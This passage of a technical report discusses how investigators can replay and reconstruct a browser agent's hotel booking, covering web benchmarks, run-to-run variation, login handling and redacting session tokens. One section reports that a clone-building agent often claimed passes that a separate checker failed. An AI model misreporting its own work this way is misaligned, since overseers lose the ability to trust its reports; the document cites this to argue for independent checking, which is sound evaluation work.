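| Locator that uses an attribute or text | 537 | 50.4% |
| Locator that uses a position in the page | 247 | 23.2% |
| Missing, invalid or unexpected value | 162 | 15.2% |
| Popup that appears or disappears | 53 | 5.0% |
| Page reload that starts or stops being necessary | 38 | 3.6% |
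| Longer or shorter user session | 28 | 2.6% |

Hammoudi built her categories from 722 breakages in five of the applications. The 343 breakages in the other three all fit these categories, which suggests that the list is fairly complete for this kind of test.

These are shares of causes, so they don't measure how likely a script is to fail. One locator can count three times if its attribute, DOM position and index all became wrong. The tests didn't use pixel positions, which agents that work from screenshots usually target. Hammoudi counted a breakage only when a test stopped working, so the count could have missed locators that matched the wrong element but let the test finish.

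In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Zhang, Yao and colleagues turned human demonstrations from Mind2Web into Selenium scripts and tested the longest one for each of 120 live commercial websites. About a year and a half after the demonstrations, all 120 scripts failed. The researchers repaired them until each passed at least twice, but six months later 98 (81.7%) failed again.

Poor locators contributed to 99 of the 120 original failures, often alongside other causes. Of the same 120 scripts, 42 contained outdated data, such as fixed dates, and 30 no longer matched the site's sequence of steps. A log that includes a July hotel stay could fail for either of these last two reasons even if every button kept its name.

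The second failure rate is far higher than the one Pan and colleagues found. They had to repair only 18 of 542 replayed demonstrations within three months. The two groups selected their tasks differently, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose long ones, which have more steps that can break. Neither rate applies directly to an agent's log, but both studies show that a fix can stop working within months.

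### Waiting for the page

The agent typed the guest's name at 14:07:40 and clicked a button 32 seconds later. A replay program that performs the two actions back to back may click before the page has enabled the button. Keeping the logged pause helps, unless the site is slower during the replay.

Most testing tools therefore use waiting rules, which delay an action until the page meets a condition. Zhang and colleagues set Selenium to wait until each target was present, visible and ready for use. Faults in the tool's waiting behaviour still contributed to 26 failures. Often, another element covered the target. In 24 scripts, the target seemed ready but parts of the page it depended on had not settled.

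They describe a timing fault on the travel site Agoda, where a script sets the ages of two children. After the script selects the first child's age, the list of ages can remain in the DOM for a moment. The script then looks for "7 years old" for the second child, finds that option in the first child's list and tries to click it just as the list disappears. This causes an error, but with slightly different timing the click might have changed the first child's age instead, which could change the hotel price.

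Playwright is stricter than Selenium because its checks also wait until an element has stopped moving and nothing covers it. These checks need a target element, which a click at bare coordinates doesn't specify, so the investigator has to add a condition, such as waiting until "Confirm booking" appears at that position.

Waiting for the wrong thing can also break a replay. Hammoudi found scripts that waited for a page reload that no longer happened in the new version, and others that didn't wait for a reload the new version had added. Logging how long each action waited and what condition ended the wait helps a reviewer distinguish a slow page from a missing button.

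### Repairing an action that no longer works

A self-repairing locator stores several descriptions of the same element. If the button's identifier has disappeared, the tool might try the button's text and then its position. Other repair methods compare versions of the website. *WATERFALL* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco, 2016) proposes working through the small changes between releases instead of comparing only the releases. The hotel's developers could do this, but an outside investigator rarely has the old versions.

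Stagehand, an open-source library from Browserbase, can reuse a stored action and use a model to find the target again if the action fails. Browser Use can rerun a saved history by looking for the logged elements on the current page. Both save work on repeated tasks because the model doesn't have to plan the whole task again.

Model-assisted repair can work well. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the 98 scripts that had failed again, along with the error messages and a screenshot with numbered elements, and let it propose up to five fixes for each script. They report that it repaired 81 of them, although their figures for the individual causes add up to 80. It fixed most of the locator failures but none of those caused by waiting or popups.

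The researchers counted a repair as successful if any of the five fixes got past the failed step. That is reasonable for a tester who wants a working script, but an investigator also needs to know whether the new target means the same thing as the old one.

Suppose that by June the hotel has replaced "Confirm booking" with two buttons, "Book non-refundable" and "Book flexible, 18 euros more". A model could choose either one and finish the booking. The original agent never faced that choice, so the model has made a new decision in June, and everything after it follows from that decision. The log should record the repair:

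```
{"step": 12, "logged_target": "Confirm booking",
 "result": "not found", "repair_by": "model",
 "candidates": ["Book non-refundable", "Book flexible, 18 euros more"],
 "new_target": "Book non-refundable"}
```

A repair is easier to defend if only the button's internal identifier has changed, because the investigator can show the old and new buttons side by side, with the same words and function. Treating them as the same button is still a judgement, and the other party should be able to check it.

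*TimeWarp*, a benchmark with six designs of the same three websites, found that recorded action sequences could not be reused across designs, even though the tasks and data were the same. It instead used a general plan written for each training goal, which worked across designs because a model chose the actions for each one. This approach succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks.

### Finding the point of divergence

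The point of divergence is the first step at which the observed page differs from the logged one. To find it, the investigator compares the page just before each action with the page saved before the same action in March. A live replay in June might look like this:

| Before step | Page in March | Page in June | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | room list, room 214 at 142 euros | the same | none |
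| 10 | room page, "free cancellation" | room page, "non-refundable" | terms |
| 11 | booking form, name field empty | the same | none |
| 12 | "Confirm booking" at (912, 640) | "Switch to room 215" at (912, 640) | target |

The replay diverges at step 10, even though the click on "Reserve" still works and the next page looks the same. From then on, the program is booking a different offer. An investigator who looked only for failed actions would miss this, because the program can complete all four steps.

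The comparison needs a rule for what counts as a difference. The proposal *reproducible agent trajectory*, which is for checking the work of coding agents, requires every byte to match. That suits software, but on a web page a rotating photograph or an advertisement would produce a difference at the first step every time. For the hotel, the investigator can compare the visible text, form values, page address and intended target, and list the differences they ignored. Reporting the first difference of any kind also helps in case the other side disputes that list.

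A report on the divergence should include the step number, both versions of the page, and the comparison rule. It should also state whether the replay continued and whether anyone repaired an action. Even if the pages match, the server state may differ, because the hotel could have changed something the page doesn't display.

AgentLab, a set of tools for testing browser agents, includes a ReproducibilityAgent that re-runs an earlier experiment on the same tasks with the same seeds. According to AgentLab's documentation, it reuses the model's old answers instead of calling the model again. It still reads the current page and builds a new prompt from it, the text the model would have received. A viewer then shows the differences between the old and new prompts.

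*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) warns that two runs may diverge quickly after an early difference. The first few comparisons are usually the most useful, because later differences may only result from the first.

The method compares prompts, so it can miss anything the prompt leaves out. AgentLab can shorten a long page by cutting text from the bottom, where hotels often put their terms. A prompt can also change because the software has changed. If a newer version has added a setting, the facility gives the old agent the default value without warning. An investigator should therefore save the software version as well as the prompt, and compare screenshots or DOM snapshots when the prompt might omit the terms.

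### Leaving the recorded path

Replaying an agent's actions on a recorded page works only if the recording contains the files those actions need. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li et al., 2025) builds short tasks for browser agents, such as choosing a date in a calendar, from WARC recordings. If an agent does something that requires a file missing from the recording, the replay server displays an error.

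On the hotel page, the calendar might open even though the agent never used it, because the recording includes its script. Choosing another date would cause a cache miss, because the recording lacks the response. The hotel may still have had a price for that date in March.

This limit sometimes reveals a misplaced click. If the click requests room 215, the recorded page has no response for that room and the replay fails, whereas the same click would work on the live site. This check requires strict request matching, because a loose rule could return the page for room 214 instead.

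The limit also affects an agent re-run on recorded pages. Suppose the model chooses room 215 this time, gets an error because the recording has no response for that choice, then goes back and chooses room 214. The final booking matches the original only because the response for room 215 was missing. The investigator should stop the run at the first missing response, or at least record the agent's first choice separately from its final one.

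### Why an agent re-run makes different choices

During a re-run, the agent's model writes each answer in tokens (short pieces of text) and normally chooses each token partly at random, so two runs can differ even if the first page is identical. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) gives this as one reason a web agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Slow pages and temporary server errors are others.

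A small early difference can grow, because each action changes the page that the next one depends on. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that results varied more on complex tasks across several business applications, where agents had more decisions to make, than on simpler tasks.

An agent's results can vary substantially between runs of the same tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) includes three runs of an agent on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark with its own copies of websites. The agent solved 65.4% of the tasks at least once but only 43.3% every time. It therefore solved about 22% of the tasks in some runs but not others, and a single run of one of these could have suggested either that the agent could do the task or that it couldn't.

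*GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability on desktop tasks, even though every run started from the same restored state. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of the tasks scored zero on at least one of three runs and above zero on another.

Two runs can have the same pass rate but different results on many tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini worked from screenshots and passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but about 48 tasks (17.3%) had a different result the second time. Roughly 24 changed from pass to fail, and as many changed from fail to pass.

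Results on some tasks are much more stable. *ContractBench* (2026) tested agents under a simulated clock and found that 86.6% of its combinations of model and task gave the same result every time. Most of the variation came from eight tasks in which timing mattered. Conditions are less controlled in a live booking, so the hotel agent's results would probably vary more. Even when two runs get the same score, the agent may have taken different actions in each.

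Operators can reduce the variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, to zero, as AgentLab does in its reproducibility mode. The agent's actions may still differ between runs. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same agent both succeeded and failed at the same task under deterministic settings. *PersonaTrail* also reports variation at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to 1.4 percentage points over three runs on live sites. It attributes this mainly to changes on the websites, but the experiment couldn't separate those from variation in the model.

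The model may also have changed since March. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* notes that commercial providers can update a model without changing its name. The paper compares two versions of GPT-4o, used with very similar agents. The WebArena score rose from 23.5% to 31.4% with the newer version. The researchers suggest that training improved the model's reasoning, but they say the newer version may have learned from public benchmark material. Either way, someone who re-ran the task with the newer version would have tested a different agent.

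### What repeated runs can show about the original decision

The most useful test repeats only the decision in question. If the operator saved the complete input for step 10, including the instructions, earlier messages and page, the investigator can send it to the same model version many times with the same settings. This avoids differences that build up over earlier steps and requires no action on the hotel's site.

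If the model clicks "Reserve" in 19 of 20 runs, that suggests the original click was typical of the model, given that input. If it never clicks "Reserve" in 20 runs, the original click was probably unusual, but the result doesn't show that the model would never click it. A model that clicks the button 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of not clicking it in any of 20 runs (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The investigator can then change only "free cancellation" to "non-refundable" in the input. If the number of clicks falls from 19 to 4, the label strongly affects this model's choice. If it falls from 19 to 18, the model would probably have booked the room anyway, and the user may have good reason to stop using the agent for such purchases.

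When the page is missing, the same comparison can provide weak evidence about the label. Investigators would build two versions of the page that differ only in the cancellation terms and run the agent on each. If it clicked in 19 of 20 runs with "free cancellation" and 4 of 20 with the other label, the original click would be 4.75 times as likely under "free cancellation" (0.95 / 0.20). If both labels seemed equally likely beforehand, this would raise the probability of "free cancellation" from 50% to about 83%. If the counts were 19 and 18, the probability would barely change.

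That calculation depends on how closely the rebuilt pages resemble the originals, and 20 runs give only rough estimates. It also requires the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn by June. Asking a model why it clicked in March can't replace re-running it, because the model has no memory of the session and would write a new explanation from whatever input it receives.

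## How agent benchmarks freeze websites

Repeating one decision 20 times only works if the page stays the same for all 20 runs. Benchmark developers have this problem on a much larger scale, because they want to compare agents tested months apart. They have four main ways to freeze a website: saving static snapshots, replaying recorded traffic, building a working clone, and saving only the pages that an agent cites in its answer. An investigator can borrow something from each but, unlike a benchmark developer, can't choose which websites to freeze, because they have to be the ones the agent visited.

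### Static snapshots

The 2023 benchmark Mind2Web came with stored copies of its pages. Yuan and colleagues explain that it used them to score agents one step at a time. The agent receives a saved page from a human demonstration and predicts the next action. The scorer compares the prediction with what the person did, then loads the next saved page regardless of what the agent chose. Since the agent's choices never change anything, nothing has to be reset.

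*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) criticised this kind of scoring because it ignores other routes to the same goal and doesn't test whether the agent reached it. If the hotel agent had opened the panel with the cancellation deadline before clicking "Reserve", it would have lost a point for departing from the demonstration, even though it had been more careful. The format is still close to what an investigator needs to test a single decision. The investigator also sends one saved page to the model, but counts the model's choices instead of marking them right or wrong.

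Sun, Shi and Chen (2025) let agents move around inside a snapshot. Their benchmark, WebArxiv, has 510 tasks on a stored copy of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. It scores only the final answer, which must match the reference exactly. They built it in four stages:

1. A program saved each page's HTML, a full-page screenshot and the accessibility tree (the simplified list of elements that a browser prepares for screen readers). It always used version 118 of Chrome, the same operating system and the same window size.
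2. A crawler started from the site's category pages and saved the pages it reached, with their style sheets and scripts.
3. An isolated browser with the same rendering engine displayed the stored pages, so neither the live site nor a browser update could alter them.
4. Each task received a package containing its snapshot, screenshot, accessibility tree, hashed metadata and a log of a person's actions.

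To start again, the tester reloads the stored pages. Sun and colleagues say the copy is faithful because arXiv's server writes its core pages in full, without relying on scripts in the browser. The hotel's room page, by contrast, needs a script to turn the code "FC-48" into a label. Snapshots also handle searches poorly. A crawler can follow links, but a results page exists only after someone submits a query, so a snapshot can hold results only for the searches its makers anticipated.

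Sun and colleagues also discarded tasks whose answers would change. Of 1,000 candidates, they removed 225 that were too similar to others, 98 that they couldn't annotate reliably, and 167 that had expired. This filtering makes the benchmark better, but it excludes time-sensitive questions such as "What does room 214 cost?"

### Replayed traffic

Replaying recorded traffic lets a page's own scripts run, so an agent can do more than on a static copy. Kar and colleagues describe World of Bits (2017) as an early benchmark that stored web traffic to make offline approximations of websites, though only for simple tasks. WARC-Bench (ICLR 2026) also replays recorded traffic, but with more complicated pages. Of its 438 evaluation tasks, 260 use real websites and 178 use pages that a language model wrote. The real websites come from a set of 29, including GitHub, Zendesk and Google Earth.

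A person can do each task in 1 to 20 actions, for example by moving a slider or replying to a comment in bold. Each environment consists of one WARC file, a starting address and sometimes the time of capture. Every run gets a fresh copy of the environment, so nothing an agent does carries over to the next run.

At the end of a run, a short piece of code checks the result. If the task is to set a slider to 4, the code reads the slider's value and tests whether it equals 4. Other checks compare the page's address or the agent's answer with the expected one. An investigator can do the same in an action replay, for instance by reading the name field after step 11 instead of judging from a screenshot whether the guest's name is there.

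These checks work because the scripts keep the slider's value in the browser. A recorded server doesn't save changes. If the recording contains the hotel's confirmation page, replaying step 12 may display it, but no booking will have been made. Opening "My bookings" afterwards would show whatever the server sent in March, or an error.

Srivastava and colleagues list missing responses and volatile parameters as limits of the method, and add that sites that use Cloudflare or block robots often can't be archived. Their claim that WARC files "allow us to exactly replicate websites" is too strong, given the differences that Hantke and colleagues measured in WARC replays.

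The largest collection of this kind is Weblica-Cache, for which Kar and colleagues kept about 15,600 recorded environments and tasks. They took the tasks from a pool covering 146,000 websites and matched them to the recordings. They acknowledge that the method only works for sites that give stable recordings, and that stateful tasks, such as filling a shopping cart, are difficult to capture with caching alone. To cover these tasks, they had a coding agent write about 2,800 synthetic websites that store this state in the browser.

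### Working clones

A clone is a new website that imitates an existing one and has data that agents can change. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues used open-source software to build a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing an online store. They filled these with data sampled from real sites and created a shop customer with more than 35 orders over two years.

Because real server software runs behind the pages, an agent can place an order or delete a review and the change persists. Scripts then return each site to the same starting state. The scoring programs check what the agent achieved, such as whether a file has the right contents, so the agent can complete the task in any way. A later revision, WebArena Verified, aims to make the scoring more reliable. The clones take up a lot of space. *TimeWarp* reports 89 GB for the encyclopedia alone. They also imitate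 kinds of website more than particular pages, so WebArena's shop can't show what Amazon displayed on a given day.

Two years later, *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues) imitated 11 websites, including Airbnb, Uber and United Airlines. Its copies have fixed prices, availability and dates, log the agent in automatically and leave out CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block bots. They keep changeable data in localStorage, a store inside the browser, instead of a server database. Visiting an address that ends in "/clear" resets this data.

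A program scores an action by comparing the changes in the store from before to after the task with a list of expected changes. A language model grades answers to questions against a rubric. The tester can also slow a site down or trigger a particular error, such as a ride service failing to find a driver, which they couldn't do on a real website.

An operator could make the same before-and-after comparison by saving the browser's storage before and after each action. On some sites, this would show that the agent put a room in its basket, but it wouldn't show the booking, because a real hotel stores that on its server.

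### A clone that looks right but works less well

All this construction takes a lot of manual work. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that builds clones automatically. An AI agent explores the real website and saves the page structure, images and screenshots, along with what each page looked like before and after an action. The agent uses this evidence to write a local version of the site that has its own changeable data and can be reset. A second agent, which can't edit the code, tests a frozen copy of the clone. If a button doesn't behave as the evidence shows it should, the first agent repairs it. If the evidence doesn't show how the button should behave, the first agent checks the real site again.

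The collection contains 244 sites. For 84 of them, the recorded model costs averaged $2.63 per site, but this leaves out some model calls and the cost of running the browsers. Xie and colleagues compared five clones with versions from WebHarbor, a project in which people build copies with the help of coding agents:

| Test | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Page states that reviewers judged equivalent to the original | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
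| Interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The reviewers didn't know which system had made each copy. The first row is somewhat less reliable because the saved originals for two of the five sites had display faults. Still, the copies that looked more like the originals passed fewer interaction tests, so an investigator who chooses a copy by its screenshots may get the one that is worse for testing clicks.

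A clone can also contain invented facts, such as the product and store data that the system made up for its copy of Best Buy's homepage. Xie and colleagues reasonably point out that a site can still function with fictional data. An agent can learn to use a shop with invented prices, but such a page can't help settle a dispute over a price.

All 244 cloned homepages returned a normal response, but those of Cohere and United Airlines were blank because their scripts had failed to run or load. Xie and colleagues examined 113 of the sites further and found no confirmed problem on 70 of them.

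The system's own checks also passed clones too easily. In 219 cases where the building agent reported that its clone had passed, the separate checker passed only 56, failed 139 and found the original site blocked in 24. These figures exaggerate the problem because the two checks often covered different versions or conditions. Xie and colleagues found evidence of a concrete defect in only 39 cases. Even so, those cases are a good reason for someone other than the builder to check a replay before anyone relies on it.

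### Saving the pages an answer cites

Some questions don't require a copy of the whole website. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) contains 130 long research tasks on the live web, such as finding several pieces of furniture within a budget. Because the answers can change over time, the benchmark has no fixed answer key. Each task has its own judging program, which extracts the claims from the agent's report and compares them with the text and screenshots of the pages the report cites. Human reviewers found that 99% of the judgments were correct.

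This kind of check needs only a handful of pages. If the judge opens a cited shop page a month later, it may mark as wrong a price that was correct when the agent answered. Saving each cited page when the agent delivers its answer avoids this problem and takes little effort. The agent can do whatever the live web allows, but nothing resets the web between runs, so a second run uses a newer version of it.

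An operator who relied on this method alone would probably lose the hotel dispute. The agent's final message might cite only the booking confirmation, while the words "free cancellation" were on the room page at step 9. Pages that the agent read but didn't cite would be missing, including any where it overlooked a warning. The copies should also come from the agent's own browser, because a separate program that fetched the pages after the session wouldn't have the user's login and might receive different terms.

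### Sites that resist recording drop out

A frozen benchmark leaves out the websites that its makers couldn't freeze. Srivastava and colleagues chose their 29 sites partly because they could record them. Kar and colleagues kept a recorded session only if an agent completed its task from the stored responses. Sun and colleagues picked a site whose pages hardly depend on scripts. A good result for an agent or a replay program therefore describes the websites the makers kept, and overstates how much of the web people can replay.

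The construction records for 85 of WebAnything's sites give an idea of how much this can matter:

| Outcome | Sites |
|---|---|
| Passed | 59 |
| Original site blocked access | 15 |
| Failed | 6 |
| No report | 5 |

Excluding the blocked sites and those without a report gives a success rate of 91% (59 of 65). Counting all 85 sites gives 69%. Xie and colleagues don't calculate an overall rate because their acceptance criteria changed between versions. Neither percentage is precise, but the choice of denominator alone changes the result by more than 20 points.

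Weblica-Cache's filter could drop a recorded session because the recording failed or because the agent failed, so it also discards good recordings of difficult tasks. The ratio of its 15,600 environments to the 146,000 websites in its task pool is therefore a poor measure of what share of websites can be recorded.

The sites that drop out are unlikely to be a random sample. When Xie and colleagues tried to compare some clones with the current websites, they couldn't reach 8 of the 12 planned page states. The rental site Apartments and the music marketplace Discogs blocked access or required a check, and LinkedIn showed its login or public pages. Sites that sell things or hold personal accounts have the most reason to block automated visitors. Disputes about an agent's actions are likely to involve such sites, so an investigator will probably have more trouble than the benchmarks suggest.

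To learn how often a recorder works, an operator should test it on a random sample of its own agent's sessions and include in the total those for which the recorder saved nothing.

### The same site in six designs

Freezing one version of a site hides how agents react when the design changes. *TimeWarp* tests this on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, using six designs that represent different eras of the web. Repeating 231 goals in each design gives 1,386 tasks. The designs are imitations made with the help of old pages in the Internet Archive, not archived pages. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in each version. Versions 1 to 5 run from the early web to current design, and version 6 is a plain, minimal interface.

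| Who did the tasks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, from screenshots with numbered elements | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| The same model, from the page's HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
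| People | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |

People did equally well on every design. The first agent completed eight times as many tasks on version 4 as on version 1, but the same model varied much less when it read the HTML. This fits the developers' explanation that the look of a page changes more between eras than its underlying code. The agent trained on version 1 got worse as the designs differed more from that version. Training on five versions largely removed the effect, even on the sixth, which was left out of training. The models are small and do badly overall, so larger ones may be less sensitive to design.

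Suppose the hotel redesigned its website in April and the investigator re-runs the task there in June. If the agent fails to find the booking form, the new design may be the only reason. The result would be weak evidence of how reliably the agent worked in March.

A rebuilt page can have the same effect. When the investigator compares the two cancellation labels on rebuilt pages, the layout may shift both results away from what the model would have done on the original page. Both rebuilt pages share that layout, so a difference between the results is still more likely to come from the label than from the layout.

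### Realism against repeatability

Zhou and colleagues built their own websites because live ones present CAPTCHAs and change without warning, which makes comparisons between agents unfair. Yuan and colleagues object that such clones lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays, which makes agents look more robust than they are. Testing on a clone without a cookie banner would never reveal the misplaced click in the earlier hotel example.

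One compromise is to add disturbances like those of the live web on purpose. WebForge, a system by Yuan and colleagues, puts pop-up advertisements, cookie requests and delays into the websites it generates. Every agent then gets the same disturbances, but they are the developers' guess at what the web is like.

WARC-Bench offers some evidence that real pages are harder. Its development set mixes real and synthetic pages, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and agent design scored lower on the real ones. GPT-5, for instance, completed 61.7% of tasks on real pages and 72.7% on synthetic pages. The tasks also differed, however, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

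*Mind2Web 2* argues for testing agents on the live web. It contends that benchmarks with fixed answers diverge from what people actually ask, since many everyday questions are about current prices or stock. The paper found that agents struggle with tasks that need real-time information, a weakness that a frozen page could easily hide. The live web is also a better test of whether an agent is fit for use today.

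The two approaches can be combined by training on frozen websites and testing on live ones. Kar and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations, then on recorded and synthetic websites. Its success rate on Online-Mind2Web's live tasks rose from 28.6% to 39.2%. Part of the gain may come from the demonstrations, but the frozen sites were evidently useful without being perfect copies.

### A plausible page or the page the agent saw

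A benchmark can use any plausible page as long as every agent gets the same one. If a clone shows 130 euros instead of 142, the comparison remains fair because every agent gets the same wrong price. An inquiry needs the page that one agent saw, including whatever was unusual about it, so the same error in the hotel dispute could lead to the wrong decision.

Developers make pages uniform by fixing the clock, skipping the login and leaving out banners and bot checks. These changes also remove evidence. In the hotel case, the date, the login or a banner could each explain what happened. Developers can also discard a website that doesn't replay properly, but an investigator has to report that failure as a finding.

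| Method | Can it show the terms of 3 March? | Best use in the hotel inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Static snapshot | yes, if someone saved it during the session | repeating the decision at step 10 |
| Replayed traffic | yes, as far as the recording goes | opening the panel, checking where a click lands |
| Working clone | no | letting the agent run through to "Confirm booking" |
| Cited pages | only if the answer cited the right page | checking what the agent told its user |

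A clone is still useful in the inquiry because it is the only one of these options that lets the agent complete a booking again without creating a real reservation. The investigator could compare the two labels on it by counting completed bookings instead of clicks on "Reserve".

The report on such a test should identify which parts of the clone come from saved evidence and which the investigator made up. Xie and colleagues' system makes a similar distinction by going back to the original site instead of treating a guess as an observation. In June the investigator can't go back to the March page, so whatever fills a gap in the saved evidence has to stay marked as a guess.

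## Pages behind a login and pages that differ by visitor

The hotel agent was logged in on 3 March, and the hotel may have offered free cancellation only to members, or only to some of them. The investigator needs to know how the site recognised the agent, because that affects who could get the same page again.

### How a site recognises a visitor

When a user logs in, the browser sends the password once. The server checks it, starts a session and returns a cookie containing a long random identifier. The browser attaches this cookie to every later request, and the server uses the identifier to find the account. Some sites instead use a token, a similar string that the page's scripts store in the browser and add to requests.

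Sites can also recognise visitors who haven't logged in. A cookie from an earlier visit may contain a visitor number, and the network address gives a rough location. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists the browser version, language, screen resolution and installed fonts among the traits a script can combine into a fingerprint. A fingerprint can identify a browser even after its owner has deleted every cookie.

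Logging in to the same account again doesn't guarantee the same page. If the customer logs in from a new laptop in June, their membership level may have changed. The new laptop also lacks any cookie that put the agent in a test group, and the hotel now applies its June rules.

### Three attempts at the hotel page

Replaying the recording doesn't require a password, because the hotel's responses from 3 March contain the logged-in customer's page. But a script may still check whether the browser has a login cookie. If the agent logged in before the recorder started, no recorded response sets that cookie, and the script may display "Log in to see member prices" even though the recording includes those prices. Adding a dummy cookie with the right name often fixes this. Some tokens also contain an expiry time that scripts can read, so a replay run in June may go to the login page unless the browser's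 clock is set to the time of the session.

A new login in June shows what the hotel offers this customer now. The customer should log in personally, since the hotel may send a code to their phone. The room page won't show the terms from March, but the account may still list the booking with its cancellation rule.

If the investigator opens the page on another computer without an account, it shows what the hotel offers a stranger in June.

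| Attempt | Date | Visitor | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay from the recording | March | the customer, through the agent | the terms the hotel sent to the agent |
| New login | June | the customer | the terms this account gets now |
| Investigator's visit | June | a stranger | the terms the public gets now |

Comparing the replay with the customer's new login mainly shows the effect of the date, and comparing that login with the investigator's visit mainly shows the effect of who is visiting. The customer and the investigator should make their June visits within minutes of each other, on the same network and with identical browsers. If only the customer sees "free cancellation", the login probably explains the difference in June, and the hotel may have had a member offer in March too. If both see "non-refundable", the hotel may have changed its terms or ended a member offer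 since March.

The hotel's lawyer will probably compare the replay with a stranger's visit in June. Both the date and the visitor differ in that comparison, so it can't show whether a difference between the pages came from the date or the visitor.

A copy of the page saved in March by an unrelated visitor would show whether the hotel made the offer to everyone. A public archive may have one if its crawler could open the page without logging in.

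### What archives save from sites with a login

Instagram is an example of how a login requirement affects archives. In *Examining the Challenges in Archiving Instagram*, Zheng and Weigle (2024) collected index data for 75,378 Wayback Machine captures of the 25 most followed accounts' pages. More than 80% of the captures from 2012 to 2018 were replayable. In August 2019, captures began to redirect to Instagram's login page, around the time Instagram started to limit how many posts people could view without logging in.

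Zheng and Weigle report that less than 10% of these accounts' captures have been replayable since 2020. They also report that the share was below 40% in late 2020, so the 10% figure probably applies to the years after 2020.

Zheng and Weigle cite even lower figures from a study by Haley Bragg. By 2022, only 1.23% of the captures of pages belonging to 12 prominent anti-vaccine campaigners were replayable, and only 3.34% of the captures of health authorities' pages. The percentages are not directly comparable with Zheng and Weigle's, because Bragg counted all captures in the total, including redirects that only led to another address for the same page, and Zheng and Weigle left those redirects out.

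Replayable captures can also be incomplete, and more than half of those in Bragg's study lacked at least one post image. But Zheng and Weigle found that a blank-looking capture may still have the captions and follower count in its source code. If an archive's index lists the hotel's room page for 3 March, the investigator should open the capture to check that it isn't the login form, and read the source if the page looks empty.

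A web archive can sometimes record pages that require a login. In August 2023, Zheng and Weigle logged in to Instagram through Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, and opened the singer Katy Perry's page. They could also see which accounts they followed, so a capture made this way could contain private details about whoever logged in.

Archivists call captures of pages that differ by visitor "personalised representations". If one capture of a hotel's room page came from a logged-in member and the next from someone who wasn't logged in, a reader could mistake the difference for a change in the hotel's terms. Kelly and colleagues wrote about this problem in 2013.

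### Working credentials in recordings

Recording while logged in gets around the login page, but the recording then contains the session cookie. A server usually checks only whether the identifier in that cookie is valid, so anyone who copies the cookie into another browser may get into the account without a password or phone code.

If the recorder was running during the login, the recording may contain the password too. Tokens can also appear in URLs, hidden form fields, DOM snapshots and saved browser storage. Removing the cookies doesn't remove these.

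In 2023, an intruder stole session tokens from HAR files that customers of Okta, a provider of login services, had attached to support requests. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, reports that the intruder had access to files in the support system from 28 September to 17 October. The files belonged to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of Okta's total, and the intruder used the tokens to take over the sessions of five customers.

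One of the five was the internet company Cloudflare. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach*, a Cloudflare employee had recently created a support ticket that included a session token.

Okta investigated for 14 days without noticing the downloads. Its staff were checking the log for files opened from support cases, but the intruder had used a separate "Files" tab, which created a different kind of log entry. Anyone who stores agent recordings should make sure the access log covers every way of opening them.

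Okta revoked the tokens in the stolen files. It also introduced a feature that makes administrators log in again if their network changes, so a stolen token is less useful on another network. Tech Newsday's *Okta customers' data exposed in support system breach* (2023) reports that Okta advised customers to remove credentials, cookies and session tokens from HAR files before sharing them.

An operator should revoke the session as soon as the agent has finished. Closing the browser may leave the session valid on the server, so a "log out of all devices" function is safer if the site has one. Revoking the session disables every copy of its cookie, including copies the operator doesn't know about. It doesn't affect offline replay, which never contacts the hotel's site. Before sharing the file, the operator still has to remove passwords, personal data and any tokens that remain valid after a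 logout.

### Removing tokens without breaking the replay

Deleting tokens can cause cache misses. Suppose the room page's HTML contained a token, and a script added it to the request for the member price:

```
HTML      <meta name="token" content="m4x9">
Request   GET /api/member-price?room=214&token=m4x9
```

If the customer removes the token only from the recorded request, the script still finds "m4x9" in the replayed HTML and puts it in the address. If addresses are compared exactly, no recorded response matches, so the price is missing.

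Replacing every token with the word "REDACTED" restores the match but can cause a worse error. Suppose the agent opened the room page as a guest, with the token "g1p8", and again after logging in. The two requests differed only in the token. After the replacement they have the same address, so the replay may show the guest price on the member's page.

Consistent placeholders solve both problems. The redaction tool gives each token its own placeholder and uses it wherever that token occurs:

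```
g1p8  ->  TOKEN-A
m4x9  ->  TOKEN-B
```

The script now finds "TOKEN-B" in the HTML and requests an address that contains it, which matches the recorded member request. Cookies cause fewer problems because replay programs seldom use them for matching. Replacing cookies with placeholders is still better than deleting them, because the placeholders show when the agent was logged in and when its session changed.

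Some tokens need more care:

- The same token may also appear in an encoded form or inside a compressed response, so the tool has to decode the data before it searches.
- A token may contain information that scripts use, such as its expiry time or the membership level. The tool can keep that part and replace the signature, the part that lets the server verify the token. The script still works, and a server that checks signatures will reject the token.
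- A script may calculate another value from the token. With the placeholder it gets a different result, and the investigator has to treat that value as a volatile parameter.

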